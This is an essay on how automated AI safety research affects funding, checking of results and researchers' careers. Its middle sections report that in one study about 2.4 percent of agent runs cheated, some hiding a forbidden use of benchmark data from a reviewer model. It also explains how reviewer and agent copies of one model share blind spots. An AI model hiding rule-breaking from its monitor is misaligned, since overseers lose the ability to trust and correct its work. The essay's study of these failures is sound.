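A task is easier to automate when people can check the result with little effort, specify the job exactly and get feedback quickly, and when there are many examples to learn from. Execution meets all these conditions. Formalisation meets few of them, and Africa thinks most research plans are stuck at that stage. Three of the five plans he considered state that they do not yet have precise questions to ask. He recommends grants for open-ended work, for formalisation and for senior researchers with good judgement, whose decisions become more valuable as experiments get cheaper.

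The forecast period runs from September 2026 to March 2027. OpenAI's November figure of 46 percent for two-to-four-hour research tasks is well short of near-full automation, although the tasks were not specifically about safety. But a funder does not need to wait for full automation to follow the advice, because if an agent does half of these tasks alone, hiring someone mainly to do them is already a poor use of a grant. Africa's claim that formalisation will resist automation has less support, and he calls the quantitative evidence "thin".

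Evidence published five months later suggests that Africa may have been too cautious about open-ended technical work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested the results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

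For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because each winning method had the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

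Cost may matter more to a funder. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, excluding the hardware used to train the models, and the researchers cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960 and test about 150 ideas, while paying one person for eight hours would cost $1,200 and produce one untested idea.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs, which did no better than 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. People had already chosen the behaviours and the benchmarks, so this result may not contradict Africa's claim that good direction becomes more valuable. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to other benchmarks. Nobody automated the choice of several good measures of deception, which is close to what Africa calls formalisation.

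### Which safety work people can check

Africa's advice depends on what AI can do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI alignment, starts from whether people can check the work. If researchers can tell good work from bad, they can use those judgments to train AI and correct its mistakes, which makes it safer to hand over the work.

Carlsmith thinks people can check empirical safety research much like ordinary science. If agents report that a training method makes a model lie less, another team can train a second model the same way and ask it new questions. Researchers may disagree about why the method works, but competing explanations usually predict different results, so an experiment can distinguish them. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology this way.

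Conceptual research is harder to check because no experiment settles it in time. Suppose an agent argues that tests on today's models will reveal whether a far more capable future model is deceptive. The future model does not exist yet, and once it does, it may be too late to discover that the argument was wrong. Until then, people can only think about the argument and debate it. Carlsmith sees the long-running disagreements in philosophy, politics and futurism as signs that this works poorly.

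Carlsmith and Africa agree that AI will take over execution first and that big-picture judgement is the hardest part to hand over, but their reasons differ and lead to different advice. Carlsmith notes that AI models are already better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, so AI may become good at conceptual work before anyone can tell that it has. People would then be needed to check the work even though they no longer did it best. But people have a poor record in conceptual debates, so hiring more of them might not improve the checking much.

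Carlsmith also expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual research, for example by testing thousands of ways for people to judge arguments with AI help. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI that can do alignment research as well as top experts will mainly take a lot of empirical work. This is a good reason to spend more on safety experiments, but little reason to spend more on the people who run them.

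### Why good AI work still needs checking

Even if agents' safety research were as accurate as that of the best human researchers, its errors could be more dangerous than theirs, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

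Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a company relies on three tests, each of which would miss a deceptive model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If the same blind spot causes all the errors, all three will miss it one time in ten, a hundred times as often as a company that assumed independence would expect. Each test could be sound by itself, so a reviewer who read each report separately would find nothing wrong.

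In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Safety research often can't rely on this, because the real test is releasing the model, which could be catastrophic if the model is deceptive. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that developers must train agents to do hard-to-check research reliably the first time, and that human approval is too flawed a signal to train them on. They also suggest that people might at first set research goals, judge what the results imply and combine them into an overall assessment. As automation proceeds, people might act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

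The number of people needed to check AI agents' work depends on how much of the checking AI does. In the invented research project described earlier, people spent eight hours checking the agents' work. At that rate, a safety team running ten times as many projects would need ten times as many hours of human checking. If an automated reviewer did most of the checking and left a person 24 minutes per project, the team would need half as many human hours as it did before the increase in projects.

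Automated checking already works to some extent. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each agent's code before it ran and reject any method that broke the rules. Automated monitoring also found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent). Some of those agents had hidden a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get it past the reviewer. The monitoring therefore caught cheating that the reviewer had missed, but nobody knows how much both missed. The agents and the reviewer were also copies of the same model, and Bowkis and colleagues expect such copies to share blind spots.

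Even if automated reviewers became very good, there would still be a reason for people to check safety work. An auditor who relied entirely on a company's own model to judge that company would not be independent. The auditor could use a rival's model, but someone would still have to choose it and take responsibility for the verdict. That may preserve some jobs for people who vouch for safety work, though probably far fewer than the number of people who now do that work.

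### When to leave the field

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of alignment research. Human researchers would then have no technical reason to stay, but they may not notice when it happens. An organisation could test for it by giving agents human direction on some projects but not others, then having outsiders judge the results without knowing which were which. The 60 runs by Chen and colleagues were a small version of this test, and they suggest that people who mainly propose ways to improve existing scores should already be looking for other work. People who build the measures, or decide whether a high score means a model is safe, have more reason to stay.

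New researchers should probably stop entering the field before experienced ones leave, because the benefits of training come later. Lermen (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance that AI research with no human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. Anthropic benefits if investors believe this, and safety research may take longer to automate than the work Clark had in mind. Still, starting a five-year doctorate in 2027 would probably be a large risk, while a ten-week fellowship risks little.

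People who leave research can still work on AI safety. Żurek finds that the field also lacks experienced operations managers, security specialists, grantmakers, and policy staff who understand the technology. Researchers who have supervised others could move into some of these jobs. But if many experienced people left research as soon as agents could match them on benchmarks, few would remain who could notice if the benchmarks stopped measuring safety.

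### Learning judgement without running the experiments

Beginners who use agents could still learn judgement from experiments, and perhaps learn it faster. A beginner who needed a month to build each experiment saw twelve results a year, while one who directs agents could see that many in a few weeks.

Beginners learn from a result only if they made a prediction first. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write up its method before seeing any score, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. Beginners could also write down, before seeing a result, what they expect and which result would change their mind. In the duplicates experiment, a supervisor might ask a beginner to find the second explanation, that the model improved because it had read more code, before mentioning it.

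Supervisors could also give beginners reports by AI agents that contain known errors, and count how many each person finds. Beginners would then practise the skill employers say they lack. The managers MATS interviewed reported that junior engineers often accept AI output uncritically, whereas experienced ones notice bad design and correct it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such exercises teach judgement as well as doing the experiments does. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* argues that even the existing programmes have not been properly studied, because a high placement rate cannot show whether a fellowship helped people or picked those who would have succeeded anyway.

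Current fellowships already teach some judgement. In Anthropic's four-month programme, fellows choose a project proposed by a mentor and shape it together. Over 35 percent of past fellows later joined the company to work on safety. A funder that follows Africa's advice could therefore stop paying beginners for the experiments they produce but still pay for their training, and judge that spending by whether they become able to supervise others. The training would take up the time of senior researchers, the scarcest people in the field.
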